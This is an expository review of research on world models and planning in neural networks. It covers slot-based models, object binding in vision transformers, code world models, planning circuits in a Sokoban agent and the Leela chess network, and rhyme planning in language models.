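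Masking also helped on a test about videos of colliding objects. On questions about what would have happened if things had been different, it raised accuracy from 48% to 69%. With another slot encoder, accuracy on these questions was 41% without masking, 60% when two objects were hidden during training, and 34% when four were hidden.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, August 2026) suggests a simpler way to get the PushT result. It used the same dynamics model and planner throughout, with slots taken from an encoder called SlotContrast at different stages of its training. Success on PushT rose as the slots separated the objects more cleanly, with a correlation of 0.96, and then levelled off. The encoder may also have improved in other ways as it trained, so the correlation doesn't prove that cleaner separation caused the gain.

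With good slots, Nazirjonov and colleagues' model succeeded in 85% of trials without masking or readings of the robot's own position. The full Causal-JEPA recipe, which uses both, also scored 85% in their tests, though its slots were visibly worse, splitting objects up and mixing them with the background. Without the position readings, masking two slots in training cut the good encoder's success from 85% to 34%. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that masking had helped the weaker encoder by making the model rely on the position readings, not by teaching it how objects interact. Reliance on those readings can't explain the gains on the collision videos, which have no robot.

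The second task, moving a cube, was less informative. Random actions succeeded 48% of the time, and improving the slots soon stopped raising the success rate. The measure of slot quality also depends mostly on the large robot arm, while success depends on the small cube.

Another test changed the appearance of the scenes after training. On PushT, the slot model handled new object colours best, DINO-WM's performance fell only moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. The slot model and DINO-WM both use frozen, pretrained image features, whereas LeWM trains its own encoder on the task. The pretrained features therefore seem to matter more for robustness than the slots do. Every model failed when the objects had new shapes, which change how they move when pushed.

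Slots should be more useful when objects hide one another. *SCOUT* (2026) reconstructs a partly hidden scene as separate objects and plans with rollouts of them. It succeeded in 80.8% of simulated tasks on average, against 72.8% for the strongest competitor. With unfamiliar objects, both rates fell by about five points, to 75.4% and 67.6%, so the object structure did not reduce the loss. Most of *SCOUT*'s failures began with a wrong reconstruction of what was hidden, such as a small, barely visible target in the back row.

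Whole-scene models still match or beat slot-based models in several tests. DINO-WM has the highest score in Nam and colleagues' comparison, DreamerV3 does about as well as Slot-MPC on the button and lever, and LeWM solves nearly all PushT trials with a single vector. But dividing a scene into objects should help most when the number of objects changes, and the planning tests of Slot-MPC, Causal-JEPA and SlotContrast keep that number the same in training and testing for each task. So we don't know whether a model that learned with two blocks could plan with five.

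### Do objects emerge without slots?

DINO-WM may do well partly because its image features already contain some information about objects. These features come from a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and updates a vector for each patch over many layers. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these vectors encode which patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe on pairs of patches, x and y:

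score(x, y) = σ( (W₁x) · (W₂y) + b )

W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, because belonging together is a relation between patches. A probe that only added the features did worse.

The probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly on DINOv2-Large. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" would score 72.6%. The probe therefore closed 64% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. On networks of a similar design, it scored 84.2% when the network was trained on image labels and 82.9% when it was trained to match images with captions, but it scored only 76.3% on a network trained to reconstruct missing parts of images. How well the probe can tell whether a pair comes from the same object therefore depends on how the network was trained, and training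 to reconstruct pixels seems to work poorly.

A network could do fairly well at judging whether two patches belong to the same object by recognizing categories, since a dog patch and a chair patch must belong to different objects. To check for this, Li and colleagues built a probe that assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories. It did worse than the pairwise probe. They also made a picture containing two identical red cars. The middle layers increasingly distinguished the cars, but later layers grouped all the red cars together.

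Li and colleagues then took the part of the activity that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of each image. A measure of how well the network's features could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network's original training loss rose by 9%. When they instead gave each patch the average signal for its true object, the score rose to 37.0%. The features are evidently less useful without this information, but shuffling may also have damaged other information in the same part of the activity. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that grouping causes better performance.

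The signal also has a short range. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate that two patches belong together changes with the distance d between them, using only pairs that really do:

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

In one set of photographs, the average estimate fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5, so the first term shrinks by almost two-thirds every 5.5 patches, and the constant c was 0.43. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe and in objects of different sizes, though its steepness depended on the probe.

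Some decline is unsurprising, as Singal points out, because nearby patches tend to look alike. But the decline means that an overall accuracy of 90% can mislead, because two random patches of one object are usually close together. In a separate set of photographs, the probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest. The part of the signal that doesn't fade seems to reflect category. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap for a simple comparison of features.

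Even perfect grouping would not produce a set of persistent objects, because grouping links patches that are visible in one image. When a ball rolls behind a screen, no patch shows it, so there is nothing to group, while an amodal model would keep updating the ball's position and velocity. When the ball comes out, the model also has to identify it as the ball that went in, and grouping each frame's patches separately doesn't do this.

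Links between pairs of patches need not add up to whole objects. In a picture of a long train, each patch might be linked to its neighbours while the front and back remain unlinked. A slot instead represents the whole train as a single vector, whose future values a dynamics model can predict. But for a task like PushT, where everything stays in view, a grid of partly grouped patches may be enough.

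### World models written as code

Computer programs can represent objects most explicitly, with a named variable for each piece on a board and a function that updates the variables after a move. Language models can now write such programs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes writing the world model, which the language model does, from producing predictions, which happens when the program runs.

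Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain language and records of five games. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the state, works out what each player sees, and gives the rewards. The researchers used every recorded move to test whether the program predicted the right result. They sent error messages from failed tests back to Gemini, which revised the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out.

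To choose a move, a standard search algorithm ran 1,000 simulations with the program, trying promising moves more often. The team tested ten games, including four they had invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them in training. In nine of the ten, the planner did at least as well as Gemini did when choosing moves directly. In the five games with nothing hidden, it was also about as strong as the same search using the game's real code, so the written models were accurate enough for planning.

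In card games, the state includes cards the player can't see, so Gemini wrote a second program that guesses the hidden history from the player's own observations. The researchers checked each guess by running it through the game program and comparing the results with what the player had seen. This is close to Grush's scheme, in which a model of the state produces an expected observation to compare with the real one. In the hardest version, the game records never revealed the hidden cards, so a program could pass this check even if its hidden variables differed from the real ones.

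The approach failed to accurately model gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 requests to Gemini, the program still predicted fewer than 80% of new moves correctly. It beat Gemini playing directly, but only because Gemini played very badly.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good model for planning either. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues that accuracy on randomly played games can't show that a program is good enough to play well. For example, a chess program that lacked the rule for promoting pawns would pass every test if no pawn reached the last row in the recorded games, but a strong player would soon exploit the missing rule.

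*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the agent isn't given the rules. It compared versions of an agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose controls, rules and goals the player has to discover. One version only had to keep written notes about how the game worked, and another also had to maintain a program that simulated it. A third had to simplify its program regularly, and a fourth also had to check the program by replaying all its past actions and exactly reproducing every recorded 64 by 64 frame. Agents were scored out of 100, based on the levels they completed and the number of actions they used.

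| Language model and effort setting | Notes | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |

Requiring the model to maintain a program didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The version that checked its program always scored highest, sometimes by very little, and used roughly two to three times as much compute as the version with notes. Using a better language model made a larger difference. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with both versions, scoring 96 with notes and 99 with a checked program.

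These results don't show that an agent can do without code, since the version with notes could still write and run short programs. Rodionov ran each version only once per game, and the two newer language models came out after the games, so the games may have been in their training data. The comparison also can't show whether the agent with notes had an equally good model of the game inside the language model.

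Code has done worse at the physics of contact. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) compared six methods in which a language model writes the dynamics as code. On PushT, these methods succeeded in 0% to 2% of trials, even though the programs received the exact positions of the objects. The same planner succeeded in 96% with the true physics simulator, so the failures came from the written models. Some predicted that the block would never move. LeWM, which works from images and uses its own planner, also reached 96%.

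In Bai and Xiong's own method, people supply a few possible forms for the dynamics, short experiments select one, and an algorithm fits its constants to recorded movements. Its success rate averaged 69% over four tasks, compared with 45.5% for the best of the six other methods, but was only 22% on PushT. When the true simulator rechecked the most promising 30% of plans, success on PushT rose to 96%. The program could find good plans but couldn't rank them reliably, because a small error about when contact occurs can make a good push look like a miss. The six other methods all used the same language model, Qwen3-Coder, and a stronger one might write better physics code.

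Code can also supply the state for a model that produces images. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a scene in a program and updates it, and a video model renders that state as detailed images. An object can then stay in the program while out of view, and the video model only has to draw it when it reappears.

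## Do game-playing agents plan with what they represent?

A model-free agent has no explicit transition model, but training may still have produced something that serves the same function. Researchers have looked for this mainly in Sokoban and chess, where a good move can depend on events many moves later and a computer can check which moves are right.

### A network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle played on an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The player has to get four boxes onto four targets by walking into the boxes to push them. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

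In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that plays Sokoban very well. The versions described here have three layers. Each layer is a grid laid out like the board, with 32 activations per square, which the network updates mostly from the activations of the same square and its neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times; each run is called a tick. It learns by trial and error, mainly from rewards for getting boxes onto targets, and isn't trained to predict the next board. Even so, DRC agents outperform MuZero at this game. They also solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for the first few steps, which gives them extra ticks before they start moving.

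An agent that benefits from extra time may be planning, or it may be using learned rules of thumb, which might also improve with more computation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC agent to find out whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This is close to the usual definition, except that the predictions don't have to come from a separate transition model.

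### Arrows on a map

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations belonging to that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores its information about a square in that square's activations.

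The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of moves. They trained probes to predict what the agent would do at each of the next ten steps, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself. The agent's plan therefore seems to mark directions of movement on a map of the board without recording when each move happens.

The arrows the researchers drew usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed from tick to tick, with several growing at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. The researchers designed these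 levels by hand to make the routes easy to see, so the examples illustrate how plans change but not how often.

They measured the benefit of extra time more systematically with a trap. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridors were 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when they were 14 squares long. This fits a search that works back from the far end of the corridor and has to reach the mouth before it can affect the first push. But almost any method would show some delay, because information about the far end mostly has to travel through the network from square to square.

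The interventions provide stronger evidence. For each possible answer, such as "pushed left" or "never", a trained probe has 32 weights. Adding these weights to a square's activations makes the network represent that answer for that square. The researchers used levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained probes.

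| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random edits | Box goes the long way | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The arrows clearly influence what the agent does, but a network that followed its arrows without ever evaluating them would also pass this test. Bush and colleagues came closer to testing evaluation in another experiment, which used 200 levels with the corridor trap that the agent couldn't solve without extra time. They edited the agent's representation of a single square, the target at the corridor's mouth, to indicate that the agent would later step there. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

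The edit contained no information about which way to push the box. To respond as it did, the network had to combine the planned walk through the corridor with the fact that a box on that square would block it. The experiment is much like the test suggested earlier for the robot vacuum cleaner.

### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network of the same size. They could read the plan without probes because many of the network's channels have a simple meaning. A channel is one of the 32 activations per square, taken across the whole board. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right.

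The researchers classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold the routes of boxes or of the agent. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover the more distant future, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square now and another downward across the same square later. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. It fell by 11% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

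The routes grow through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how the values on one square affect those on nearby squares. One set of kernels detects boxes and targets and starts a route beside them. Another set extends a route by one square, either forward from a box or backward from a target. The kernels that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner. Walls add negative values, which stop a route from running into them.

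A small nine-square example shows how these parts work together. The columns are A to C from left to right, and the rows are 1 to 3 from top to bottom. A box is in A1 and the target is in C3. Walls run below row 3 and to the right of column C, and the rest of the room is open. The table lists which of these nine squares have high values in the two channels that matter, leaving out weaker turns.

| Stage | "Box down" is high on | "Box right" is high on |
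|---|---|---|
| Routes start at the box and the target | A1, C2 | A1, B3 |
| Each route grows by one square | A1, A2, C1, C2 | A1, B1, A3, B3 |
| One direction wins at A1 | A1, A2 | A3, B3 |

At the first stage, the network marks both useful directions for moving the box out of A1. It also marks the two squares from which one push would put a box on the target, C2 (pushing down) and B3 (pushing right). At the second stage, the forward routes reach A2 and B1, and the backward routes reach C1 and A3. This completes two routes, one going down and then right, the other going right and then down.

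The box can leave A1 in only one direction, and the network selects one by having the channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. If "down" has a value of 0.6 on A1, "right" has 0.5, and each is reduced by the other's value, "down" becomes 0.1 and "right" becomes −0.1. The extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value spreads along the weaker route and erases it. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this suppression in a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

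The network drops blocked routes in a similar way. If there were a wall in A3, its negative value would spread back to A2 and A1. The network would then reject "down" at A1 and keep the route that starts to the right. The researchers tested this in a larger level where the network first follows a dead end and then backtracks. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall. They made the same kind of edit in cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a negative value had been followed by a sharp fall in the value on the neighbouring square. The edit prevented the fall in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

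To turn the plan into a move, the network copies the box's route into the channels for the agent, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Other channels select the direction at the agent's current square. After each move, the new image cancels the completed part of the route.

### Part of a transition model

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and their negative values encode that a box can't enter a wall. But Taufeeque and colleagues don't report any part of the network that predicts the whole next board from the current board and a move. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, which is where predicting whole boards would help most.

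The network also compares routes in a simple way. A shorter route normally wins because it connects the box to the target sooner. The values in the path channels don't measure a route's length, even though the agent lost a little reward with every step in training, which made shorter solutions worth more. To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was missing its last two squares, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

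The method carries over to unfamiliar levels. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards (counting the outer walls) but could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15. On larger ones, its routes faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. If the network had relied on memorised layouts, strengthening these weights would hardly have helped it solve levels larger than any it had trained on.

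Four other DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. Their shared design makes it easy to grow routes square by square, and Sokoban suits this because boxes and targets are obvious places for routes to start. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

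### Later moves in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves. This part is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It receives one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass, and its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600. It was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, so training rewarded it for predicting what looking ahead would reveal, whether or not it looks ahead itself.

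Jenner and colleagues needed positions where looking ahead was likely to matter. They began with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning first move and a solution of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela receives only the starting position, so any sign of the rook's move in its activations is information about a future move.

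To find out which activations matter, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different input. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.

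In the middle layers, the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) was unusually important. On average, replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing those of the next most important square, excluding the first move's destination and the squares that had been changed, would lower it only to about 37%.

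The researchers also found one route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers move information between positions using attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often copies from the third move's destination to the first move's. The strength of that link is a single number among about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

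Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a knight or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's destination, which should hide what the rook would do from there. Blocking the heads for the piece that moved had an equally large effect in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

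Finally, a probe given the first move's destination could identify the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This is less convincing evidence than the interventions, because the random network is a weak baseline. The rest of a forcing combination is often easy to guess from its first move, so a decoder that used simple facts about the position might score well above 15%.

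### Longer lines and alternative lines

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to later moves and alternative lines. Probes could still find the destination of the fifth move. For the seventh, their accuracy was low but better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square also affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle.

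To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. When Cruz disrupted the square where one line's third move would end, the network often became more likely to begin the other line. We would expect this if the network weighs the two lines by what happens later in each.

However, the mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move ended and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It matters much less in most other types of three-move puzzle. The head is also more active when the line ends in checkmate, while a different head seems to play a similar role in longer lines that don't. Such sacrifices are over-represented in the data because weaker networks tend to miss them.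 The first two moves end on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection.

Probes can find the opponent's replies in the network, but patching the squares of those replies has little direct effect when they differ from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

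### Finding the right move and playing another

Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle or late layer but no longer did after the final one. Using selection rules like those of the 2024 study, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

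The signs of look-ahead were still present in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe could find it 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The forgotten puzzles differed in the kind of move they required. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. The late layers generally gave more weight to keeping the king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

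To test whether this caution was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues edited the activity after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

The edit probably did more than uncover answers the network had already worked out, because it also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Most solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with a check or a capture, so a network that plays more aggressively will find some of them by habit. So will the middle layers, which already favour aggressive moves. To test whether the right move depended on look-ahead, the researchers cut the link between the third move's square and the first move's in forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was active and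 the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. The right move lost first place in 30% of these puzzles. In the rest, it must have had other support, from other forms of look-ahead or from simple habits.

The cautious choices are mistakes. When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it gave an average of 93% of its weight to the correct move. Training on such positions would have favoured the sacrifice, but they were probably too rare to overcome a preference that works well in ordinary games. A network can therefore represent the right future and let it influence the decision, yet still act on something else, so a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead.

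### Could pattern matching explain the results?

A chess network might contain a great many patterns that span several moves. One could consist of a knight that can go to g6, a pawn that has to capture it, and a rook that can then reach h4. To apply the pattern, the network would have to check that h4 is available and that the king can't escape. Activity at h4 would then affect the choice of first move, and a probe could find h4 in the network. Most of the 2024 results are therefore compatible with pattern matching, even though they show that the network uses information about later moves. Cruz also concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

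As with the local rules in Othello-GPT, testing on unfamiliar positions should help distinguish stored patterns from a general procedure. Some findings in chess favour a general procedure. The piece heads seem to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. The head in layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five, so the network doesn't need a separate mechanism for each depth. But the network's dependence on the type of puzzle suggests a collection of specialised tricks. The evidence best supports general fragments, such as how a rook attacks, that the network chains together for a few moves in familiar kinds of combination. I wouldn't call this a search. Testing Leela on chess with a slightly altered rule, as Cruz suggests, would help show how general these fragments are.

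The case for planning is much stronger in Sokoban, because researchers can follow the computation and disrupt it at particular points. Changing the sign of the value at a wall produces a route through that wall, and editing the agent's future path can make it move a box aside. We wouldn't expect either result from a memorised response to a layout. Bush and colleagues also made walls appear mid-game, which never happened in training, and the agent found a new route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent didn't take it in two of five examples. So the DRC agent does plan, though it is better at avoiding blocked routes than at finding the best one. The theorem on general agents doesn't cover this agent, because it has only one kind of goal.

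### When the input is already the state

Neither game is a good test of whether a network builds an amodal model from sensory signals, because these agents, unlike Othello-GPT, receive the board directly. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied receives a label for each square, such as "wall" or "box". The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied receives an image with one coloured pixel per square, which contains almost the same information. Leela receives grids showing where each type of piece stands. In Grush's equations, the measurement O changes almost nothing, so a model of the input and a model of the state are nearly the same.

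The Sokoban results show that planning doesn't require predicting a series of complete observations. Mel's robot predicted one image after another, whereas the DRC network fills a single map with arrows. Each arrow stands for a future push, which appears nowhere in the input, so the arrows are amodal by Grush's definition. But the map has the same layout as the input, so it would count as modal under the stricter resemblance test. That layout comes from the network's design and would probably be there whatever the arrows stood for.

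One could distinguish the two possibilities by having an agent play Sokoban through a camera that moves around the room and sometimes loses sight of a box. If the agent's arrows stayed attached to places in the room as the image shifted, and its routes still took the unseen box into account, it would be planning with an amodal model. If the arrows moved with the image and the routes no longer took the hidden box into account, its model would be tied to the camera's view.

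## Do language models plan ahead?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a line break. Most of the model's training rewards it for predicting the next token, so it could in principle produce each word without representing where the sentence is going. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to match a sound from an earlier line.

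### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written a sensible line and found a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

The researchers used a second network, called a transcoder, to break the model's activity into features that people can label. They then traced which features led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the end, since "like a" leads more naturally to an animal than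 to a habit. The researchers also tried a similar edit at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

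*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a network represents a later word, and the representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to it. A network writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", which would be forward planning. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so this isn't backward planning. A successful probe can't establish either kind of planning. If a network always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output several steps ahead, although the task needs no plan.

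Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test checks whether a model plans one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

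Both kinds of planning are weaker than what the Sokoban agent does. Writing towards a chosen word doesn't require predicting the results of several actions and comparing them. The plan is also about the model's own text, so a model could plan rhymes well without representing anything about rabbits except the word.

### Three verdicts on open models

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude because they can't access the model's internal activity. Three 2026 studies looked for rhyme planning in models that anyone can download, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found rhyme planning in all 23 models they tested. Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning of rhymes but little backward planning. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme from internal activity at the line break in all three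 model families they studied, but only one of their 14 models used that information there.

Maar and colleagues tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token of a new poem. When that token was the last word of the first line, every model shifted towards the new rhyme, and most produced it about as often as they normally rhymed.

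To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" had originally ended in "trick". All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a different rhyme, they supplied the new sound about as often, so the planned rhyme had already affected the words before it.

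Hanna and Ameisen steered models toward a new rhyme by editing rhyme features at the end of the first line. The largest model they tested normally rhymed about 60% of the time, and when steered it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, kept steering, and let the model finish each. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so the different words in the steered line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

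These two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues remove every other source of the rhyme, so their test can detect even a slight hint of it in the unfinished line. Hanna and Ameisen leave the model with a strong signal for the rhyme, which may let it find a rhyming word for almost any line. Differences between models can't fully explain why the results differ, because Maar's 23 models include several from the Qwen-3 family.

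The hint may also come very late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models sometimes activate a feature for a word such as "night" shortly before writing "in the night". They saw little sign of planning earlier in the line. Near its end, features marking that position caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Maar and colleagues found something similar in one version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In four couplets, two attention heads carried 59% to 93% of the steering effect, and they usually mattered towards the end of the second line. Preparing a two-word phrase counts as backward planning, but it involves much less planning than composing a whole line around its ending.

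### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui tested where in the text a model stores the information it uses. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one word, such as a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They then copied the activity at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. The copy worked if the model finished the "fright" couplet with a line rhyming with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often this worked for the two largest models in each family when they copied all layers at once.

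| Model | Copying the first line's last word | Copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word before the line break to the line break itself. Replacing the activity at that word works well in the early layers but stops working at around layer 30, just as replacing the activity at the line break begins to work. Five attention heads carry most of the information. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activity at the line break at the best single layer.

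In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than a probe at the next token, but replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect. Probes alone would have suggested that this activity mattered more than it did.

The high numbers for the last word are weak evidence of planning. That word sets the rhyme, so copying its activity is close to changing the prompt, and even a pure improviser would respond. Three hypothetical ways of writing a couplet show what each test can distinguish:

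| How the network finds its rhyme | Does editing the first line's last word change the rhyme? | Does editing the line break change it? | Does the unfinished line hint at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks back only when it needs the last word | Yes | No | No |
| Looks back near the end and prepares a short phrase | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stores the rhyme at the line break and writes towards it | Yes, in early layers | Yes | Yes |

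Most open models seem to prepare a short phrase, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B seem to store the rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Ma and Rui didn't test. A network could instead prepare the whole second line by looking back at the first line before every word, which would give the same results as preparing a short phrase. So finding no effect at the line break doesn't rule out planning.

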